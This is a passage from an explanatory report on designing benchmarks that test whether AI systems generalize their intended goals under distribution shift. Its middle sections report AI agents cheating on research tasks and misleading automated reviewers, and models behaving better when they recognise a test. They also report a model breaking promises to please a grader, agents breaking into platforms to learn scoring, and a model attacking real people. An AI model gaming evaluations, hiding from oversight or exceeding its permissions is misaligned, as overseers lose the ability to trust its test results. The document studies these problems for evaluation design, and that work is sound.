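Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that automated researchers are prone to cheating, including a 2026 Anthropic study on automating weak-to-strong research, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They therefore had one AI monitor review each method's code before training and another read the agents' transcripts afterwards. They excluded 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) for cheating.

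In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only a resubmission reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none of the 39 became a reported method. The count includes only cases the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

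Copying a benchmark's format is cheating under these rules, but it closely resembles training a CoinRun agent on moved coins. The winning method against deception shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. The agents were optimizing the known-facts, continuations and disinformation parts of MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. The winning method trained the model to stick to the facts when answering pressured questions, when writing pressured completions, and when continuing a passage that contains a planted falsehood. The agent declared in its write-up that it imitated no test item or phrasing, and the method passed review. Even so, the training data seems to follow MASK's structure. The trained model also beat the untrained one on a different deception benchmark, so it learned something more general than MASK's format.

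### The shift from test to use

Moved coins, rewritten requests and simulated conversations are all tests. In use, a model interacts with real people and its actions have real consequences, so the move from testing to use is itself a distribution shift. A model with *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognizes it is probably being tested, can respond directly to this shift.

Suppose a model has learned to behave well in tests rather than everywhere. Both goals produce the same behaviour in every test the model recognizes, so adding more such tests cannot distinguish them. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, the share of distinguishing cases is zero. A hidden-shift protocol doesn't solve this, because the model can still notice that it is in a test even if developers don't know the type of shift. The resulting error is part of the last term of the gap between a benchmark score and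 performance in the world. It is also a special case of conditional misalignment in which the cue is signs of real use.

Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, describes this as part of a wider decline in oversight. In one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

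Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower, but it comes from different tests and measures something narrower. For the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures and objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

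### What awareness figures imply about behaviour

A small calculation shows why that estimate is needed. Let *t* be the share of test cases that a model takes for tests, and *u* the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Let *G* be its rate of good behaviour when it believes it is in a test, and *H* the rate when it believes it is in real use. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

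score in tests − score in use = [tG + (1 − t)H] − [uG + (1 − u)H] = (t − u)(G − H)

With invented values of 0.96 for *t* and 0.10 for *u*, a model that behaves well 95 per cent of the time in apparent tests and 90 per cent in apparent use would have a gap of 4.3 points. If the rate in apparent use were 60 per cent, the gap would be 30.1 points. And if the model suspected a test just as often in real use, there would be no gap at all. A high value of *t* is therefore compatible with a large error or none. (The 96 per cent for Mythos 5.2 is not quite a value of *t* either, since a model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it.)

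The difference *t* − *u* depends on whether a model can tell tests from real use and whether it does so unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines this ability and this propensity separately, and also tests whether models sabotage safety research.

Researchers can estimate *G* − *H* by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and told them in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57 to 53 per cent. Safety researchers fear this pattern, in which a newer model looks safer in tests partly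 because it recognises them. But the result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction at OpenAI. They compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions.

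The two experiments' results may conflict less than they seem to, because the line peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If so, a model's belief about the *purpose* of a test matters more than its belief that it is being tested, and a single pair of rates, *G* and *H*, is too simple. A model that misreads the purpose can score too low, so developers cannot assume that awareness of being tested always inflates safety scores.

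A model can also be wrong when it believes it is being tested. During a cyber evaluation by the UK institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation. This is a good rule for benchmarks too, because discarding such cases would remove some of the most informative failures.

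Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because both *u* and *H* concern real use. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that indirect measures of awareness, such as what a model writes in its reasoning, also need deployment data to validate them. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers get closer to such data by starting their tests from past conversations with real users, stripped of identifying details. This should make tests harder to distinguish from use, but it cannot cover dangerous situations that no user has yet created, which are the ones where a wrong goal would do the most harm.

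### Keeping scoring information from the tested system

If a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test rewards, benchmark designers need to protect the scoring rule as well as the test items. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this dependence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), as reported in 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who value honesty and an automated grader that rewards finishing the task, even through lying. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise not to edit a file, although finishing the task required editing it.

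A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise in 87 per cent of cases when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The model followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of the company's leaders. A benchmark that reveals its scoring rule to such a model would mostly measure how well the model adapts its behaviour to that rule.

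Some systems look for this information. METR, an independent evaluation organization, concluded in August 2026 that agents that broke into an outside platform during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which public benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The UK AISI reports that a model facing an accidentally unsolvable task tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure from outside, which triggered a security alert but did no damage.

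A custodian who keeps a sealed shift from developers must therefore also keep it from the tested system. Chen and colleagues stored their held-out data under a separate user account that the research agents had no permission to read, and their evaluator returned only aggregate numbers. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

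These measures protect the scoring rule, but a model can still guess at it. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the models that most often stated a wrong objective also differed most between tests and use. Custodians should record what a model appears to believe about a test's purpose and check whether its score changes when that belief changes.

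## Putting the parts together: a worked benchmark design

Suppose a team wants to know whether delivery agents learn the goal their developers intended. Each level is a simulated warehouse where an order sheet names one parcel, and the agent earns reward for taking that parcel to a van. In training, the named parcel always has a yellow label and sits nearest the loading bay, so an agent can earn full reward without reading the sheet. The warehouse and its scores are invented, but measurements on real benchmarks support most of the design choices.

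The team first writes down its population of shifts, which is every change after which a competent human worker with the same sheet would still know which parcel to deliver. This includes parcels on other shelves, new label colours and a colleague who carries off the wrong parcel, but not an unreadable sheet. The team then builds 60 types of shift and sorts them into 15 families of four by what changes, such as position, labels or the number of parcels.

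### Checking that a shift tests the goal

Under the shift, pursuing the goal has to require different behaviour from pursuing a proxy. To check this, the team writes one script that follows the sheet and one for each proxy it can think of. All the scripts should earn the same reward in training, but on nearly all shifted levels each proxy script should earn clearly less than the script that follows the sheet. This check takes little work and would catch a shift that moves the named parcel but leaves it nearest the bay.

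The agent must also remain capable. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) estimate what a model can do under a shift by tuning it on up to 650 examples from that shift and taking the best result from several methods. Dividing a method's score by this *target-tuned capability* separates poor generalization from lack of ability. The estimate can be too high, because tuning may teach the model a new skill. A small Llama model reached 99 per cent on hard ranking puzzles after tuning, which Clymer and colleagues find suspicious. The model can also learn to exploit quirks of the test data during tuning. In the sycophancy tests, the correct answers always went with particular prompts, so Clymer and colleagues tuned on a version without those prompts.

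Finally, reliance on the proxy must lower the score of real trained systems. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that diagnosed collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. To use invented figures, a model that examines the lung might be right 75 per cent of the time everywhere, while one that relies on the tube is right 90 per cent of the time in training and 80 per cent at a new hospital. The model that relies on the tube scores higher in both places, so the test rewards the proxy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* says that, for a test to be reliable, the proxy's relation to the label must reverse or weaken sufficiently under the shift.

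In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) call a benchmark *misspecified* if its shift doesn't penalize reliance on a proxy that helped in training. The warning sign is *accuracy on the line*, where models that score higher under training conditions also score higher under the shift. A proxy that raised scores in training and lowered them under the shift would break this pattern. In their audit, they found the pattern in most of the leading datasets.

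According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods tested on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, score well in domains with the usual correlation between colour and label but poorly in the domain where that correlation is reversed. A benchmark with only the first kind of domain would have missed this failure.

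A shift can also pass on average while some of its items reveal reliance on the proxy and others hide it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across models, accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset where the correlation was negative and found 55,000 images where it was −0.60. Because such a search can produce a false pattern, they selected images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation weakened but stayed negative when the two groups had different architectures. They recommend running this search on every new benchmark of this type, although it requires hundreds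 or thousands of trained models.

A benchmark can measure reliance on a known proxy more directly. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) split ordinary test questions by whether a given shortcut leads to the right answer, then compared a model's accuracy on the two parts. They ranked question-answering models by average reliance on five shortcuts and compared this ranking with rankings by test score. The rank correlation was 0.70 for ordinary held-out questions, but only 0.25 and 0.09 for two popular shifted datasets, SearchQA and Natural Questions. The other three shifted datasets did somewhat better, at 0.75 to 0.81. A shifted test can therefore be better or much worse at exposing shortcuts than a test with no shift. Štefánik and colleagues attribute these differences partly to shortcuts that work in both the training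 data and the shifted data.

The warehouse team can run this check with more control. It trains agents with the named parcel away from the bay in 0, 1, 5 or 20 per cent of levels, and uses the split to confirm that agents rely less on nearness as the percentage rises. It keeps a position shift only if scores also rise with the percentage. For other families it varies the matching proxy, but it can't do this for a proxy nobody has thought of.

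### Shifts chosen because models fail them

Designers are tempted to keep the shifts on which current models do worst. Clymer and colleagues did this in GENIES, a benchmark for reward models, which judge how well a response follows an instruction. They built 69 shifts, but a 30-billion-parameter Llama model was already close to its ceiling on many of them, so they chose 15 that were diverse and on which standard fine-tuning generalized poorly.

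Choosing shifts where a particular method does badly makes a good set of hard problems but biases comparisons. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and their scores across shifts have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. If designers pick shifts where one method scores 20 points below its average, the other will score only about 10 points below its average. The second method will seem about 10 points better only because the designers didn't use it to choose the shifts.

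The GENIES results fit this explanation. The table compares LoRA, the standard fine-tuning method, with Mass Mean Shift (MMS), which evaluates responses using a direction in the model's internal activity. Each score is a method's gain in accuracy over an untuned model, as a percentage of target-tuned capability.

| Shifts | LoRA | MMS | MMS's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large changes of subject, difficulty or format | 7 | 7 | 0 |
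| Changes built to expose a particular failure | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| The 15 selected shifts | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The selected shifts come from the two categories above them, but MMS's lead is larger on the selected shifts than in either category. Choosing shifts on which LoRA does poorly would produce this result, although MMS may also be better on hard shifts.

Failure is a poor guide to proxies. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation between training accuracy and accuracy under shift was near zero instead of negative. Many such images may be difficult or mislabelled. The warehouse team therefore selects shifts by the three checks and keeps even those that current agents pass. If the team also wants a hard subset, it should choose that subset using agents that it leaves out of the comparison.

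### Withholding the tail of an axis

Within a type of shift, the team needs a rule for assigning levels to training or test. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) offers one for models that predict how vehicles will move. A *characterization function* c describes each driving scenario, for example by the number of irrelevant road users nearby. A *splitting function* f then uses that description to assign the scenario to training or test. In two of the paper's three benchmarks, f withholds from training the 15 per cent of scenarios with the highest values of c. Data quality and format stay the same across the split because all the data come from one collection.

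With a random split of about 45,000 scenarios, the average error in a vehicle's predicted final position rose by 0.6 per cent between validation and test. On the three withheld sets, it rose by 11 to 21 per cent. These sets shared at most 9 per cent of their scenarios, so they were fairly separate tests. But a withheld set isn't always harder in every respect. The set of unusual road layouts consisted largely of straight corridors, and a very simple predictor's error fell by almost 5 per cent on that set.

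For the warehouse, c can be the reward of the sheet-following script minus the reward of the nearest-parcel script on each level. The team puts the 15 per cent of levels with the highest c in the test set. If the two scripts get the same reward on every remaining level, nothing in training distinguishes this proxy from the goal. Once the team publishes c, however, the shift to the test levels is known.

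### Twenty public, twenty limited, twenty sealed

The team randomly assigns whole families to three tiers, five to each. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* similarly divided its data by type of spurious correlation, with a 70/10/20 split between training, validation and test. Splitting by family is stricter than splitting by type, because training on three kinds of label change comes close to training on a fourth.

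- **Public.** Developers receive the generator for these 20 types and may train on its output.
- **Limited.** Developers don't receive descriptions or levels. Each team may submit up to 20 agents a year and learns only whether each one beat its previous best average by a set margin. This reveals less than Thresholdout would.
- **Sealed.** An independent custodian runs each frozen agent once on these 20 types, and releases no scores until every agent has finished.

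The limited tier gives developers some guidance towards general methods, but only the sealed tier can support a claim about shifts they had no information about.

### How many shifts and how many levels

Let K be the number of shifts, n the number of levels per shift, σ_b the standard deviation of true scores between shifts, and σ_i the standard deviation of results between levels of the same shift. If the shifts are independent draws from the population, the variance of a method's average score is

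σ_b²/K + σ_i²/(K × n)

More levels reduce only the second part. A σ_b of 15 points is realistic, since LoRA's scores on the 15 GENIES shifts have a standard deviation of about 15 points. For pass-or-fail levels, σ_i is at most 50 points, and the table uses this maximum.

| Shifts | Levels per shift | Total levels | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.5 |
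| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 800,000 | 1.7 |

With 20 shifts, the standard error can't fall below about 3.4 points however many levels the team generates. Spreading the same 2,000 levels over 80 shifts would cut it from 3.5 to 2.0. New types of shift are expensive, though. For a fixed budget, the best number of levels per shift is

n = (σ_i/σ_b) × √(cost of a shift / cost of a level)

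If designing a shift costs as much as running 400 levels, n is about 67.

Grouping shifts into families reduces the actual precision. If scores on two shifts from the same family have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error for five families of four shifts rises from 3.4 to about 4.6 points. With only five families, the 95 per cent margin is then about ±13 points. Ten families of two would give about ±9 with the same 20 shifts. A team that can think of 30 different families should therefore use those rather than 15 larger ones.

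### Comparing methods on the same shifts

Differences between methods are easier to estimate than their averages, because a hard shift tends to lower both scores. The team runs both agents on the same levels, takes the difference in their scores on each shift, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √K to get the standard error. If the two agents' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across shifts, the standard error with 20 independent shifts is 2.1 points. It would be 4.7 points if the agents were tested on separate sets of shifts.

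Pairing helps less when methods fail on different shifts. On GENIES, MMS leads LoRA by an average of 6.5 points, with a paired standard error of 4.9. These figures are calculated from the per-shift scores that Clymer and colleagues list, which differ slightly from their summary figures. Most of the lead comes from one shift, in which the better response is always the shorter one in the training data and always the longer one in the test data. MMS leads by 63 points on that shift. Without it, the lead is 2.5 points, with a standard error of 3.0. MMS's first place is therefore much less secure than the averages suggest.

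The team should also report each method's worst shift. The lowest score tends to fall as shifts are added, so the team can't compare minimums from suites of different sizes. For example, if scores are normally distributed with an average of 74 and a standard deviation of 15, the worst of 20 will be around 46 and the worst of 80 around 38. The lowest measured score is also biased downward, because a shift can rank last partly through bad luck. The team can remove this bias by using half the levels to find the worst shift and the other half to score it.

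A weak agent can show a small drop under the shift because it has little performance to lose, so the drop alone isn't evidence of a good agent. Navarro and colleagues therefore report both *quality*, which compares a model with a simple baseline, and *stability*, which compares it with its own performance without the shift. Their rankings of models on the two measures were nearly opposite. The warehouse table needs scores under both the shift and the training conditions.

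### Entry rules

Undeclared test data can invalidate a result even in tiny amounts. For most of the GENIES shifts they examined, Clymer and colleagues found that replacing 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the shifted conditions completely changed how the model generalized. On the shift between short and long responses, by contrast, the model kept preferring short ones even when 10 per cent of the examples came from the test conditions. The warehouse rules therefore require entrants to do the following:

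- Declare everything they knew about the shifts, including results from earlier rounds and any contact with the designers.
- Declare all data from shifted conditions, with or without labels, and say whether they used it for training, tuning or debugging.
- Describe the pretraining data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, but a ban on other pretraining would exclude most current systems.
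- State the rule for choosing the final agent, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask, and submit one agent for every column of the results. Retraining for the training-condition score hid the damage on VQA-CP.
- Handle limited and sealed levels one at a time, with no memory between them. GENIES has a similar rule, which stops methods from clustering the test data to find the proxy.

The benchmark lists entries trained on the public shifts separately from entries that used no shifted data. Both kinds are legitimate, but their scores measure different things.

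### Baselines that exploit the construction

Before release, the team tries to beat its own benchmark without solving the task. One script picks at random among the parcels the proxies don't favour. If each level had only two parcels, this script would be right whenever the proxies were wrong, just as inverted random answers succeeded on VQA-CP's yes/no questions. With five parcels, it is right only a quarter of the time when the proxies are wrong, so the team puts at least five in each level.

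The short-and-long shift in GENIES has the same weakness, because a rule that always picks the longer response would be right every time. Even the random baseline gains 52 points on the GENIES scale, compared with 63 for MMS and none for LoRA. Most of MMS's gain on this shift could therefore come from dropping the preference for short responses, without any better understanding of the instructions.

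*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* also recommends tuning ordinary baselines as carefully as the proposed method and checking that the effect of a new training penalty grows with the penalty's weight. The warehouse team adds an ordinary agent trained before anyone knew the shifts and keeps a frozen copy as a reference for difficulty.

### The results table

The table gives the percentage of levels where the agent delivered the named parcel. The last column shows how often it delivered a wrong parcel on sealed levels. Delivering a wrong parcel suggests that the agent has a wrong goal, whereas an agent that delivers nothing may have lost its skills.

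| Entry | Training conditions | Public | Limited | Sealed | Worst sealed shift | Wrong parcel, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 97 | 58 | 60 | 59 | 27 | 36 |
| Script that avoids the proxies | 0 | 24 | 23 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Method A, trained on public shifts | 96 | 91 | 74 | 66 | 35 | 29 |
| Method B, no shifted data | 95 | 74 | 73 | 72 | 46 | 12 |
| Agents tuned on each shift | | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 3 |

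Method A leads the reference by 33 points on public shifts but by only 7 on sealed ones. The 26-point gap estimates how much A overfits to the public shifts. Suppose the per-shift differences between A and the reference have a standard deviation of 12 points. The margin of error on the gap is then about ±8 points if the shifts are independent, or ±12 with the family correlation of 0.3, so the overfitting is clear either way.

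Method B's lead over A on sealed shifts is less certain. With the same spread, the margin of error on its 6-point lead is a little under ±6 points for independent shifts and about ±10 with correlated families. But B delivers the wrong parcel much less often than A. In more than half of its failures it delivered nothing, so its developers should look for missing skills as well as wrong goals.

### Retiring shifts

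After each yearly round, the sealed families move to the limited tier, the limited families become public, and the old public families leave the ranking but remain available for training. The team then builds five new families for the sealed tier. If a family's description leaks, the team publishes that family immediately. It also removes a public shift from the ranking when a script that exploits it scores within the margin of error of the best agents.

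This schedule uses each family three times, but outsiders can't inspect a family until a year after its sealed round. An independent reviewer can check the sealed families in the meantime. Custodians who had to run agents on a developer's servers should skip the limited tier and immediately publish the families used in those runs. Running the frozen reference agent every year shows whether the new families are harder than the old ones.

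### Costs of the remedies

The table below matches each remedy to the term of the gap it addresses: the test items, the shift or the population of shifts. A team without the budget for every remedy should start with sealed families. Test items have usually caused the smaller error in image and question-answering benchmarks, and extra levels are easy to produce with a generator.

| Remedy | Term it addresses | What it leaves open | Main cost |
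|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable holdout or one-bit feedback | Items | Any method built for the known shift | Less feedback and a larger test set |
| Fresh sample, same recipe | Items | The same | Collecting new items and matching their difficulty |
| Fresh sample, changed recipe | Shift, for one change | Other changes, and this one after publication | New items plus reference methods |
| Sealed shifts | Shift | Changes outside the designers' population | A custodian, new families every round and delayed scrutiny |
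| Generator, new seeds | Items | Everything the generator keeps fixed | Low once the generator exists |
| Generator, new factors kept secret | Shift | Factors nobody thinks of | Human invention and validity checks |
| Comparison with real use | Population | Dangerous situations that have not yet occurred | Access to private data and slow feedback |
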